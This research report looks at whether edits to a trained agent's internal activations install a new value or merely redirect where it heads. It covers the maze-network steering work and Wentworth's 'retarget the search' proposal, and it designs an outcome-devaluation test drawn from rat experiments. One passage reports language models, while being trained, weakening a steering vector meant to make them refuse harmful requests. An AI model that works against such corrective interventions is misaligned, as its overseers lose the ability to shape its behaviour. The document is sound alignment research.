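# Devaluation tests for edited goals: telling an installed value from a redirected pointer

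## What an edited target is, and why pursuit alone does not show a value

Devaluation tests come from the study of animal learning. An experimenter trains an animal to work for an outcome, makes that outcome worthless to the animal in a separate setting, and then checks whether the animal still works for it. Researchers can edit a trained artificial agent's internal computations so that it pursues a new target. The edit may have given the target value in the agent's own evaluation of outcomes, or it may only have changed where the agent heads. Watching the agent pursue the target is not enough to tell which happened, but a devaluation test may help.

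### One altered number in a maze

The first example comes from *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which studied a neural network that another group had trained to bring a simulated mouse to a piece of cheese. The network is small, with 3.5 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in 15 convolutional layers, a design suited to images. At each step it takes in a 64-by-64-pixel picture of the maze and outputs a probability for each of five actions, which are moving in one of four directions or staying put. It was trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts by trial and error and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make whatever led to reward more likely. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of +10 and ended the episode.

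In every training maze, the cheese lay somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese could lie anywhere, the mouse went to it in some mazes and headed for the top-right corner, where cheese used to be, in others. Mini and colleagues could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese, using three distances such as the number of steps between the fork in the route and the cheese. Always guessing that it would reach the cheese is 71.4% accurate. An original target is whatever an agent pursued before anyone edited the agent, so the mouse had something like two original targets.

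About halfway through the network, the computation passes through 128 channels. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers, called activations, that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze, so there are 32,768 activations in all. The researchers looked at these grids with the cheese in different places and picked out eleven channels whose activations were high where the cheese was. To test whether these channels track the cheese, they replaced the channels' activations with those from other mazes. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The eleven channels therefore carry mostly the position of the cheese, along with a little other information.

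The edit sets one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the cell matching a chosen square, and the rest of the computation runs as usual. After this edit, the mouse often walked to the chosen square and ignored the real cheese.

Often, but by no means always. To measure this, Mini and colleagues took the cheese out, marked each square in turn, and computed how likely the mouse was to walk directly there. Long routes would always score badly on the raw probability, so they used the geometric mean over the steps: if the moves along a route of *n* steps have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, the score is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*). On 13×13 mazes the average over all squares was 0.647 with the edit to channel 55 alone, and 0.695 when the researchers edited all eleven channels, each with a milder +1.0. These are not success rates. If every step of a ten-step route had probability 0.647,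 the mouse would walk it without a wrong or wasted move about 1.3% of the time; at 0.695 it would do so about 2.6% of the time. (It can blunder and still arrive, of course.)

Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the researchers concluded that the network has other mechanisms for tracking cheese that they had not found. It was hardest to steer the network to squares far from the path between the starting point and the top-right corner, but the edit made it more likely to reach even those squares.

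### Why anyone would want to edit a target

Much of the interest in such edits comes from a proposal made the year before. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth (2022) suggested that people with good enough tools for reading a network's internals could skip most of the elaborate schemes for making AI systems do what their designers intend, and "just retarget the search". They would find the system's internal concept for what they want it to aim at, such as the user's intention, then find the internal process that searches for ways to reach goals and point it at that concept.

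This needs two assumptions. The first is a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly that different learners arrive at similar concepts, so the system ends up with a usable internal concept of what its designers care about. The second is that training produces a general-purpose search inside the system, a process that takes a goal as input and looks for actions that would achieve it. Wentworth argued that if both hold, retargeting removes the inner alignment problem, the risk that a system comes out of training with a goal other than the one its designers trained it towards. He did not think the basic version was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, and it does not settle which target to choose.

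The assumption about search drew the sharper objections. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied under Wentworth's post that search takes a lot of computation, so a capable system will rely on heuristics that suit its particular goal, and anyone who changes the goal must somehow change the heuristics too. Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program. If its goal were changed from winning to keeping as many pawns as possible, its endgame tables and its rules of thumb for spotting a winning move would not help. Wentworth answered that general methods can produce heuristics for almost any goal. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze makes straight-line distance a usable guide to any square in it.

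What an edit changes depends on whether Wentworth or Shah is right. In the system Wentworth imagines, the goal sits in one place and everything downstream uses it. In the system Shah expects, judgments about what is worth doing are scattered through heuristics that fit the old goal, so an edit might change the destination but leave most of those judgments intact. Mini and colleagues describe the maze network as having several context-dependent goals and redundant representations spread over many channels, which is closer to Shah's picture.

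### Policy, reward and value

An agent's policy turns what it observes into actions. The mouse's policy is a network that turns a picture into a move. Reward is what the environment gives the agent, here +10 for cheese. Value is an estimate of worth. In *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, Drummond and Niv define the value of an action as the sum of future rewards that an agent can expect if it takes that action in a given state. An agent might represent how good things are in some other form, so this report uses the wider term "value system" for whatever represents how good things are, in any form, and also affects the agent's choice of actions. Some agents may not have a value system.

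Reward cannot explain the edited mouse's trips, because the mouse had never received a reward for heading to a mark in channel 55 and nobody retrained it to do so.

Edits also differ in what they alter. A layer in a simple network takes a list of numbers *x* from the previous layer and computes *h* = max(0, *Wx* + *b*), where *W* and *b* are learned parameters and *h* is the layer's activations. An activation edit, such as the maze edit, changes *h* while the network runs. It leaves *W* and *b* unchanged, as *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) states explicitly for its own navigation agent, and the old behavior returns once the researchers stop applying the edit. A weight edit changes *W* or *b* and lasts. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) made a weight edit by transplanting a small fraction of the weights from a retrained copy of a game-playing agent into the original.

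### Two readings of a successful edit

Suppose the agent goes where the researchers wanted after the edit. The edit may have installed a value, meaning that the agent pursues the new target because its value system now rates that target highly. Similarly, someone who acquires a taste for olives goes to the shop that stocks them, tries another if it has closed, and stops going if a bad jar puts her off olives for good.

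The other possibility is a redirected pointer, in which the edit has changed where the agent heads but not how it rates outcomes. If a dispatcher changes the address on a taxi driver's screen to that of a restaurant, the driver will go there as competently as he would have gone to the old address. He has no opinion of the restaurant, so he will keep driving even if he hears that its food has become bad.

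Some of Mini and colleagues' results seem to show a change in what the mouse sees more than in what it likes, although they called the channels part of the network's "internal motivational API". They computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with cheese in the maze and without it, and subtracted this from the activations as the mouse ran. The mouse then tended to ignore the cheese, and in many mazes it behaved just as it would have with no cheese there. (The match broke down in a few mazes, so this cannot be the full explanation.) Adding the vector should strengthen a craving if the vector encodes one, but it had no effect on how likely the mouse was to head for the cheese. On this account, the edit to channel 55 makes the network register cheese where there is none, and the mouse pursues it for whatever reason it pursues real cheese. That would make the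 edit a redirected pointer, though the evidence is suggestive at best, and a network with no value system could produce the same results.

Blocking an agent's path to see whether it finds another would reveal little about whether it values the destination. A policy that has stored, for each place on a learned map, which way to go for a given destination can also get round an obstacle, with no estimate of whether the destination is worth reaching. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent guided by how closely places resembled the goal in its learned representation found alternative paths when the researchers imposed constraints, but it would also head for a lookalike region when a shorter path led straight to the real goal. The test is also impossible in the mazes used here, which have no loops and so only one route to any square.

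Pursuit can mislead in unedited language models too. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B navigate a text-based grid towards a goal square. When a locked door blocked the path, the model fetched the key every time. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. The model seems more likely to have done this because keys usually matter in grid worlds than because it wants keys, although an observer who only counted approaches might conclude that it does. Arghal and colleagues conclude that behavioral tests need to be supported by examining the model's internals.

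### Editing work since the maze

The maze result is three years old, and it came from a network that was tiny even then. Its closest successor is *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town. The agent plays a game in which it must collect a blue key, then a green one, then a red one, and finally a gem. The experiment put all four in separate arms of a cross-shaped maze with no locks, so the agent could go straight to any of them. It still took the blue key, the first in the game's order, 93% of the time. Adding the same constant, 4.8, to every activation in one layer made it go for the green key instead 94% of the time. Shifting the same layer in the other direction made it go for the red key at most 52% of the time.

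The author's explanation is that activations in this network rise as the agent collects things, so a uniform upward shift resembles a later stage of the game, when the blue key has gone and the green one comes next. If so, the edit has disturbed the agent's record of its progress through the game without making green keys more attractive. The author also warns that the shift may not work through the pathway the network normally uses to select a target, which is a reason for caution about every edit of this kind, including the maze edit.

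Others have tried edits on robots and on language models. *ManipScope* (2026) describes tests on robot-control policies in which researchers replaced some of a policy's internal representations with those from a run under a different instruction, keeping the inputs and random noise the same. The robot's commanded movements changed, but the results did not establish that they changed usefully towards the other instruction's target, so the edit may have disrupted the robot's behavior without redirecting it.

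The language-model results are cleaner. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) identifies 122 attention heads (components that gather information from earlier text) in a 32-billion-parameter coding model. Their combined output encodes the next step the model is about to program, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. When the researchers copied that encoding from a Python task into a C++ one, the model carried out the same operation in C++ in up to 96% of cases. So the encoding specifies what to do but not how, which makes it much more than a reflex. The paper defines a goal by three properties: the model commits to it before acting, can achieve it by different means, and sustains it while acting. None of these properties concerns how good the outcome is. The researchers propose that the model keeps to a goal by frequently rereading the task description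 in its prompt and working out what remains to be done. By controlling what the 122 heads read there, they could switch the model to a different step halfway through, much like changing the address on the taxi driver's screen.

All these studies measure where the agent goes or what it does next. These measurements can show that an edit redirects behavior, and how reliably, but measuring what the target is worth to the agent requires a different test.

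### Outcome devaluation

Psychologists met the same difficulty with rats and addressed it with outcome devaluation. First the rat learns to press a lever for food. Then, away from the lever, the experimenter makes the food worthless to it, for example by letting the rat eat some and injecting lithium chloride, which makes it ill. Finally the rat gets the lever back, but pressing no longer delivers food. This last phase, called an extinction test, omits the food because a rat that received it could learn on the spot to stop pressing. As Drummond and Niv explain, a rat that presses less is showing goal-directed action. It pressed because it expected and wanted the food, and it no longer wants it. A rat that keeps pressing as before is acting from habit, a learned link between the situation and the response in which the food plays no part. Which of these a rat does depends largely on how long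 it has trained. Rats cut back sharply after moderate training but carry on after extensive training. People also act in both ways. Someone who has just moved house can plan a new route home from work, but may turn off towards the old address when deep in conversation at the wheel.

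## How to devalue an edited target and read the result

The rat experiment needs two changes to suit an edited agent. First, the devalued subject and its control can start out as exact copies of the same agent. Second, the experiment has to devalue the new target and the original one separately, because the worth of either might matter.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of this design on an edited network. The closest work is a proposal by Schulz and Scheuber (2026) in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* They would train an agent through rewards, set the reward for an outcome to zero in a separate phase, and then test the agent without feedback. They want to distinguish two theories of compulsive behavior in people, so their agent has no edited target, but several of their precautions also apply here.

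### The procedure

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents that would suit the test. Each agent saw a picture of a small maze, earned +1 for reaching an object of a particular color and shape, such as a red cross, and lost 0.1 for every other step. Suppose one such agent has learned to fetch red crosses, and black diamonds in other mazes. Researchers then edit it so that it goes for blue rings instead of crosses. The red cross is its original target and the blue ring is its new target. (The edit is imaginary, but it makes the steps easier to follow.)

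The researchers begin by copying the edited agent. The copies should share whatever the training algorithm carries over between updates, such as running statistics and any past experience it replays. Otherwise, as Schulz and Scheuber point out, a later difference between the copies might come from the training procedure rather than from what happened to them.

One copy then goes into a separate room that looks nothing like the maze. From time to time, a blue ring appears on the agent's square, whatever the agent has just done, and each contact reduces its reward by one point. The training algorithm updates the network as usual. Setting the reward to zero, as Schulz and Scheuber suggest, might have no effect here, because the agent may never have earned a reward for rings. A penalty solves this problem, but it could also teach the agent to avoid something it never valued.

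The room has to be away from any route to the target, because a penalty at the end of a route may simply punish the agent for taking it. *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus‐maze* raises this problem with an experiment on mice in a T-shaped maze. The experimenters put the mice off the food over six days, while the mice were still running the maze and finding the bad food at the goal. The devaluation later changed the mice's choices when they started from the opposite arm. The mice may have been acting on the food's new value, or the bad food may only have weakened a habit of turning one way.

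Meanwhile, a control copy spends the same time in the same room and touches the same number of rings, but without penalty. It needs the same amount of training as the devalued copy because further training alone can damage an edit. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited facts in language models and then trained the models on unrelated tasks. In one setup, the edits' success rate fell from 93.2% to 50.5%. Without a matched control, an agent that had lost its edit would look like one that had stopped valuing rings.

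Matching the number of updates may not be enough, because an agent that never gains or loses anything in the room has little to learn from, so its weights might hardly change. A stricter control would receive the same penalties as the devalued copy, but only when there is no ring in the room. The two copies would then differ only in whether the penalties came with rings.

Next, the researchers freeze both copies so that the training algorithm makes no more updates. Nobody can stop a rat from learning this way, so the rat's test has to leave out the food. A frozen network could still adjust to rewards during an episode if it has a memory or receives its recent rewards as input, so leaving out reward matters for such a network too. Each episode should also start with an empty memory.

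Finally, each copy starts from the usual place in an ordinary maze that contains a ring, with the edit in force and no reward for reaching anything. The maze must not contain red crosses. If it did, devaluing crosses would make the ring the better option, which could hide the drop in pursuit that the researchers are looking for. The researchers also need many episodes because the agent's moves are partly random, so even identical copies can act differently.

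It isn't always obvious what counts as pursuit. Halbout, Marshall and colleagues (2019), in *Mesolimbic dopamine projections mediate cue-motivated reward seeking but not reward retrieval*, trained rats on two levers that delivered different foods, then let them fill up on one food for 90 minutes. The rats pressed that food's lever less, as expected, but when they did press it, they were more likely to check the food cup than after pressing the other lever. The researchers think that pressing and checking had partly become a single habitual sequence, which rats finish once they start it.

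An experiment that Drummond and Niv describe had the opposite result. Rats had to press a lever and then pull a chain to get food, and after a full meal they kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less. So devaluation can affect early and late actions in a sequence differently. In a maze, researchers should record both the turn at the fork and the arrival, and decide in advance which is the main measure. The calculations below use arrivals.

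### Two arms and a formula

The procedure so far is one arm of the experiment. The other arm uses two fresh copies of the same edited agent, but the objects in the room are now red crosses. One copy receives a penalty for touching them and the other does not. The researchers then run the same final test, measuring how often each copy reaches the blue ring.

Let *P* be the share of test episodes in which a copy reaches the ring. The devaluation sensitivity in each arm is then

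*S*(new) = *P*(control for rings) − *P*(rings devalued)

*S*(original) = *P*(control for crosses) − *P*(crosses devalued)

Both can range from −1 to 1. A positive number means devaluation reduced pursuit of the ring, and a number near zero means it made no difference.

Animal researchers often use a ratio. *Dynamic responses of striatal cholinergic interneurons control behavioral flexibility*, for example, uses a devaluation index equal to presses on the lever for the valued food minus presses on the lever for the devalued food, divided by the sum of the two. The division corrects for some rats pressing more than others overall. It can also give falls of different sizes the same score. A fall in pursuit from 0.80 to 0.40 is a difference of 0.40, and a fall from 0.20 to 0.10 is a difference of 0.10, but the ratio is 0.33 for both. The plain difference should be good enough here, because all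 four copies come from one agent and the two controls ought to pursue the ring about equally often. If they don't, it would be better to report the ratio as well.

### What each pattern would mean

The interpretation of each result follows from the definitions of an installed value and a redirected pointer, but no experiment has confirmed it.

If the edit installed a value, lowering the agent's rating of rings removes its reason for the trip, so pursuit should fall. Lowering its rating of crosses should change nothing, because that rating isn't part of the reason.

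With a redirected pointer, the agent's old ratings might still affect where it goes. Perhaps the edit makes the network register a cross where the ring is, and the agent goes there because it rates crosses highly. It is like someone following a misprinted map to her favorite restaurant. She would cancel the trip if she heard bad news about the restaurant, but not if she heard bad news about the shop that is actually at that address. Devaluing crosses should therefore reduce pursuit of the ring, while devaluing rings should not. The maze edit should produce this pattern if it works by making the mouse register cheese that isn't there.

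Alternatively, the pointer may drive action without any evaluation, like the address on the taxi driver's screen. In that case, neither devaluation should make a difference.

Both devaluations might also reduce pursuit, for several possible reasons. The penalties may have made the agent sluggish or timid in general. Or the agent may value the new target as a means to the original one, in which case devaluing either makes the new target less attractive. The key-collecting agent from the Cape Town thesis is a likely example, because the keys in its game lead to the gem. A third possibility is that the agent registers a cross and a ring in the same place, so that devaluing either one reduces pursuit.

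| Pursuit of the new target after devaluing the new target | Pursuit of the new target after devaluing the original target | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Unchanged | Installed value |
| Unchanged | Falls | Redirected pointer; the agent acts as if the original target were at the new place |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Redirected pointer; the aim drives action without any evaluation |
| Falls | Falls | General suppression, or the agent values the new target as a means to the original one |

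All this assumes that the penalty lowered the object's worth, that the agent can use in the maze what it learned in the room, and that the edit survived the extra training. If the penalty failed, the result will look like a pointer with no evaluation, so that pattern is the easiest to get by accident. Results may also fall between the rows. If an edit reaches only some of an agent's representations of a target, the agent could end up with a partly installed value and a partly redirected pointer.

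### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the researchers run 200 test episodes with each copy in mazes that contain a ring. In another 200, the mazes contain a black diamond, which the agent also learned to fetch and which the researchers have left alone. The numbers are invented.

| Copy of the edited agent | Reaches the ring | Reaches the diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Control for rings | 164 of 200 | 181 of 200 |
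| Rings devalued | 46 of 200 | 178 of 200 |
| Control for crosses | 160 of 200 | 183 of 200 |
| Crosses devalued | 152 of 200 | 180 of 200 |

Then *S*(new) = 0.82 − 0.23 = 0.59, and *S*(original) = 0.80 − 0.76 = 0.04.

To see whether 0.04 is more than noise, the researchers can calculate the standard error of the difference between two proportions, which for *n* episodes per copy is √[*P*₁(1 − *P*₁)/*n* + *P*₂(1 − *P*₂)/*n*]. It is about 0.04 in both arms, so each 95% interval extends roughly 0.08 either side of the estimate. Only the interval for crosses includes zero. All four copies fetch diamonds about equally often, so the penalties have not made the agent less inclined to fetch objects in general. Together, these results match the pattern for an installed value.

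These intervals cover only the randomness of the test episodes. Training is also random, so another pair of copies trained in the same room might give a different result. The researchers should repeat the whole procedure several times before they trust the answer.

Suppose the copy with devalued rings had reached the ring 158 times and the copy with devalued crosses had reached it only 50 times. The sensitivities would be 0.03 and 0.55, and the agent would seem to be acting as if there were a cross where the ring is. If the counts had been 70 and 76, the sensitivities would be 0.47 and 0.42, and the diamond counts would help explain why. If the devalued copies also fetched far fewer diamonds, the likely cause is general suppression. If they fetched diamonds as often as before, something must connect rings with crosses in particular.

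### Controls

The diamonds only work as a control if the penalty for rings does not spread to them. Brown and Young trained agents to fetch one kind of object, then put them in mazes with two others. The agents tended to go for objects that shared a feature with the training object, and shape usually mattered more than color. Training on one feature could also raise or lower the agent's preference for a different one. The second target should therefore share neither color nor shape with the penalized object. The new and original targets should also have no features in common, because devaluing one might otherwise partly devalue the other and reduce pursuit in both arms.

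An unedited copy should go through every phase as well. Cheng and colleagues used a similar design, with models that were untouched, only trained, only edited, or edited and then trained. The unedited copy shows how often the agent reaches rings by accident and, more importantly, whether the agent was sensitive to devaluation before the edit. If the unedited copy still fetches crosses after crosses are penalized, then either the penalty did not work or the agent never used the value of crosses to choose its moves. In either case, we would learn very little about the edit from an edited copy that keeps going for rings.

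Researchers need a manipulation check, a separate measurement of how much the agent values the object, to find out whether the penalty worked. This is simple with rats. In *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, the rats were given 15 grams of one of two foods for an hour, then took the unrewarded test, and then returned to the feeding cage for ten minutes with 10 grams of each food. The experimenters measured how much of each food the rats ate. If a rat had still eaten the supposedly devalued food eagerly, they could not have interpreted its lever pressing.

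The equivalent for the maze agent is a direct choice between a ring and a diamond. The researchers put a frozen copy of the agent in a small room, one step from each object, and record which it takes. Brown and Young measured their agents' preferences similarly, running 100 episodes for every pair of objects. They then gave each object a single score and found that the scores predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the pairs they had held back. With scores like these, researchers could measure whether rings had dropped in the agent's ranking and how far.

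The edit should be off during this check if possible. An edit that sends the agent to rings in the maze would probably send it to rings in the small room too, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that the penalty had failed. A weight edit is always on, so if the agent still takes the ring, the researchers may be unable to tell a failed penalty from a strong edit.

A copy might also stop reaching rings because it can no longer find them. Arghal and colleagues decoded their language model's internal map of the grid and found that its moves were broadly consistent with that map, even though some were poor moves on the real grid. An agent with a wrong map can fail to reach something it still wants. So the researchers should check that each copy solves ordinary mazes about as efficiently as before. If they could decode the ring's position from the network's activations before devaluation,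 they should confirm that they still can afterward. Schulz and Scheuber likewise ask for evidence that unrelated abilities are intact after any change to a network's weights or activations.

Halbout and colleagues followed five minutes of unrewarded lever pressing with fifteen minutes in which presses were rewarded again. Researchers could add a similar check by unfreezing a copy that still goes for rings and letting it receive the penalty at the end of the route. If it soon stops, then at least its earlier persistence did not come from an edit too strong for learning to overcome.

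### A bare location has nothing to devalue

The design would not work on the maze edit as it stands. Mini and colleagues measured their steering in mazes without cheese, so the mouse was walking to an empty square, where there was nothing to devalue. They could have attached a penalty to the square, but the mouse would have encountered it only by walking there, which brings back the problem of punishing the route. The mouse also could not have encountered that square in a separate room, because a square in the same position in another maze is a different place.

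*Place vs. Response Learning* describes how psychologists avoid this problem with rats in mazes. They devalue the food, then see whether the rat still runs to where the food used to be. An edited agent's target must likewise be able to appear in more than one place, so it has to be a kind of object or outcome.

The edit has to make the mouse itself look for rings. Putting a blue ring on the marked square would not quite be enough, because the experimenter would be the one tracking the ring and moving the mark to match. The mouse could follow the mark without registering the ring, and how much it values rings would then hardly affect where it goes. To check, the experimenter can leave the edit unchanged, move the ring, and see whether the mouse goes to the new position.

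### An activation that learning cannot reach

The other trap concerns activation edits. We can divide the network into a lower part, which computes an activation *h* from the picture *x*, and an upper part, which turns *h* and the other activations into a move. Normally *h* = *f*(*x*), and training can change *f*. But if the experimenter sets *h* to a constant *c*, as in the maze edit, the upper part receives *c* no matter how *f* has changed. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for research on the internals of networks, calls this a "hard intervention" because it overrides whatever normally determines the variable.

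Suppose that devaluation trains the lower part of the network to produce an *h* of −2 when there is a ring, where it used to produce 1. If the experimenter sets *h* to 5.5 during the test, the edit overwrites this change, and the agent may keep going for the ring only because of the edit. This can happen even if the edit installed a real value. If *h* is how the network represents the worth of rings, then the edit makes rings valuable, but no penalty can lower their worth while the edit is in force. Only learning in the upper part of the network, or along a path that bypasses *h*, could still change what the agent does.

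Adding a constant is better than setting one. If the experimenter adds 5.5, the upper part receives 6.5 before devaluation and 3.5 afterwards, so the effect of devaluation still reaches it. However, 3.5 might still be enough to send the agent to the ring.

Edits can change a network's activations far more than an ordinary prompt does. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, added vectors to the activations of two language models to make them perform tasks such as translating into Spanish. The vectors were 77 and 26 times the size of the typical change in activations when the prompt itself made the task clear, and they had little effect when shrunk to that size. An edit this large could easily hide the effect of what an agent had learned about rings, so it would be sensible to test each copy at several strengths. If the devalued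 copy needs a stronger edit than the control before it goes for the ring half the time, the penalty has had an effect that a single strong edit would have hidden.

Smaller edits can work if they change something the network already uses. Shih and colleagues also trained a language model to keep a running record of a changing state, then edited the model's internal version of that record without changing the written text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next operation to the edited state in 80% and 91% of cases, against about 2% for comparable random edits. This test does not involve worth, but an edit that passes a version of it is a better candidate for devaluation because later computation is clearly using the edited information.

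Researchers also have to decide whether to leave an activation edit on during the devaluation phase. It has to be on in the final test, since the agent would otherwise go back to fetching crosses. If it is also on during devaluation, the agent learns about rings in the same internal condition in which it will be tested. But the agent might learn to cancel the edit without learning anything about rings.

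Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, where they trained language models while adding a vector that made the models more likely to refuse harmful requests. After training, the vector had less effect on the models. When the researchers recomputed the vector from the trained models, it was also weaker than it should have been, but by a smaller amount. They attribute this to a model's incentive to "fight the intervention" when the training data favor the opposite behavior. In a devaluation test, an agent that had learned to cancel the edit would stop going for rings, and researchers might mistake this for evidence of an installed value.

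The edit should therefore be off in the room and on for the test, for both the devalued copy and its control. Researchers with enough computing power could run another pair of copies with the edit on throughout. If pursuit falls only in that pair, they should suspect that the agent has learned to resist the edit. They can check by using the same kind of edit to steer the agent towards something other than rings. If that edit has also become weaker, the fall in pursuit had little to do with rings.

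A weight edit avoids some of these difficulties because it leaves the activations free to change with what the agent learns. But it can't be switched off in the room, and the training there may weaken it. Freezing the edited layers may not prevent this, since Cheng and colleagues found that training only the other layers destroyed more of their edits than training every layer did. A better precaution is to measure how often the control copy goes for rings before it enters the room and again after it leaves. If the second figure is much lower, too little of the edit has survived for the test to be informative.

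## The view that abandoning the target reveals a value

Suppose the copy with devalued rings stops going for rings while its control carries on. To change course, the devalued copy had to combine two things it had never experienced together. In the separate room it learned that rings are bad but nothing about routes, and it learned how to reach objects in mazes where no route had ever ended in a penalty. If it now turns away at the fork, its evaluation of rings must be affecting its choice of route, which could not happen with a redirected pointer of the taxi driver's kind.

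The agent would not have to plan ahead. It could use a successor representation, a stored prediction of which states will follow from the present one, if it also rated those states. On this view, though, the agent's behavior must still depend on a rating of the ring. A selective fall in pursuit is also less likely to happen by accident than no change at all.

### The free food

Psychologists first applied this argument to rats. According to Edward Thorndike's law of effect, reward strengthens the link between a situation and a response. If that is all reward does, a rat that presses a lever for food is always acting out of habit.

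Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, tested this using two foods. Hungry rats earned one food by pressing a lever and received the other whatever they did. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. When the rats could press the lever again but got no food for it, the first group pressed less than the control group. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, report that the earned food was sucrose pellets and that the experimenters created the aversion by pairing the pellets several times with an injection that made the rats ill.

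The free food makes general caution an unlikely explanation for this result. Both groups had eaten both foods and come to dislike one, so caution should have reduced pressing in both. The groups differed in whether the disliked food was the one the lever had produced. In the first experiment, the rats received the two foods on separate days, so they might have connected each food with a different kind of day. In the second, the foods alternated strictly within each session, and the result was the same. Later tests, in which the rats could learn to respond for food again, confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

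Some pressing survived the devaluation. Dickinson later wrote that he and Adams had suspected habit, so even this classic result was a mixture.

A control like the free food would work for the ring experiment too. The researchers would penalize one copy for touching rings and another for touching green triangles, with both copies meeting both objects equally often. Both would learn that some object is bad, so if only the first stopped going for rings, a general wariness of objects could not explain the difference.

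### Belief and desire

In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) defend a standard they proposed in 1990. They argue that we should explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires only if experiments show that the action depends on a belief that it will bring about a certain outcome and on a desire for that outcome. A man who opens the fridge for milk believes there is milk inside and wants some. He will leave the fridge shut if he hears that the milk has gone sour, because he no longer wants it. He will also leave it shut if he hears that someone has finished the milk, because he no longer believes opening the fridge will get him any.

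An animal can want an outcome without having the right belief about how to get it. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food, and so pecked at the signal. The experimenter then arranged for any peck to cancel the food. The bird kept pecking at first but eventually stopped. Food then followed the signal again, and the bird resumed pecking. It went through two full cycles in 40 trials. The bird may well have wanted the food, but a belief that pecking brings food cannot explain its behavior, because it resumed pecking in response to food that arrived when it had not pecked.

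Devaluation tests the desire behind an action, but not the belief. *Actions and Habits*, an account of the theory that goal-directed and habitual systems both control behavior, says that showing the belief as well requires evidence that the effect of devaluation depends on the relation between the action and its outcome. Shea, Krug and Tobler (2008), in *Conceptual representations in goal-directed decision making*, similarly call devaluation a "litmus test" for goal-directed choice but credit it with establishing only two of their three conditions for such choice. It shows that the animal represents the outcome while acting, and that the outcome's worth guides its choice. The third condition is that the animal knows how its actions lead to outcomes, and for this they cite other evidence, such as rats that had explored a maze without food. Once these rats found food there, they went straight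 to it on the next occasion, while rats that had never explored the maze needed several trials.

A design with two actions that earn different foods, like the two levers Halbout and colleagues used, can also test some of the belief. *Habits as action sequences* (Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine, 2014) describes this design as the typical devaluation experiment. If the animal cuts back mainly on the action that used to earn the devalued food, it must have kept track of which action led to which food.

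Dezfouli and colleagues also ran a version with 15 people, who each made 270 choices between two options. Each option usually led to its own slot machine, but on about 30% of trials it led to the other one. Suppose someone picks the first option, lands on the second machine, and wins. If reward simply strengthened the choice that came before it, she would become more likely to pick the first option again. But if she uses what she knows about the machines, she should switch to the second option, which usually leads to the machine that just paid out. The effect of a win on people's next choice did depend on whether they had reached the machine by its usual option, as expected if they considered both the machine's worth and how to reach it.

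*Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory* gives a reason to test whether an animal is sensitive to the relation between its response and the outcome, as well as to the outcome's value. The study reactivated rats' memory of a learned response and gave some of them MK-801, a drug that can disrupt memory storage. The drugged rats were still sensitive to a change in value but seemed less sensitive to a change in the relation. One possibility is that their remaining behavior was Pavlovian, meaning that signals of food triggered the response whether or not it helped them get the food. Pavlovian responses can also weaken when the food loses value, so a drop after devaluation doesn't by itself show that an animal acts in order to get the outcome.

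For the edited agent, the belief would be that a particular turn leads to the ring. Researchers could test it by putting a ring at the end of one arm and a black diamond at the end of the other, and swapping them between episodes. An agent that has devalued rings and knows where each turn leads should choose the diamond's arm, whichever side it is on. An agent that has only become reluctant to move when a ring is visible should slow down without favoring the diamond.

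### A link made with light

The rats in these experiments liked sugar before anyone trained them, so a skeptic could accept everything so far and still doubt that devaluation reveals much about something an experimenter has put into an agent. The best biological evidence on this comes from experiments on dopamine neurons, which fire in a burst when a reward is better than expected. The standard theory treats the burst as a teaching signal. Experimenters can make these neurons sensitive to light and then trigger a burst through an optical fiber in the brain.

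*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues, 2020) followed up a 2017 experiment from the same laboratory. Rats in the earlier experiment first learned that one neutral cue, A, came just before another, X. A new cue, C, then came on together with A, and X followed as before. Since A already predicted X, the rats would normally have learned little about C, an effect called blocking. The experimenters triggered a two-second dopamine burst when X began, as if X had come as a surprise. For comparison, they also paired another new cue, D, with A, but triggered the burst two to three minutes after X had ended.

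Over the next four days, X signaled two sugar pellets. Then the experimenters presented C and D alone, without pellets. The 18 rats with light-sensitive neurons visited the food cup more often for C than for D, while 19 control rats treated the two cues alike. C had never been paired with food, so the artificial burst must have restored the blocked link between C and X, and X connected C to the pellets.

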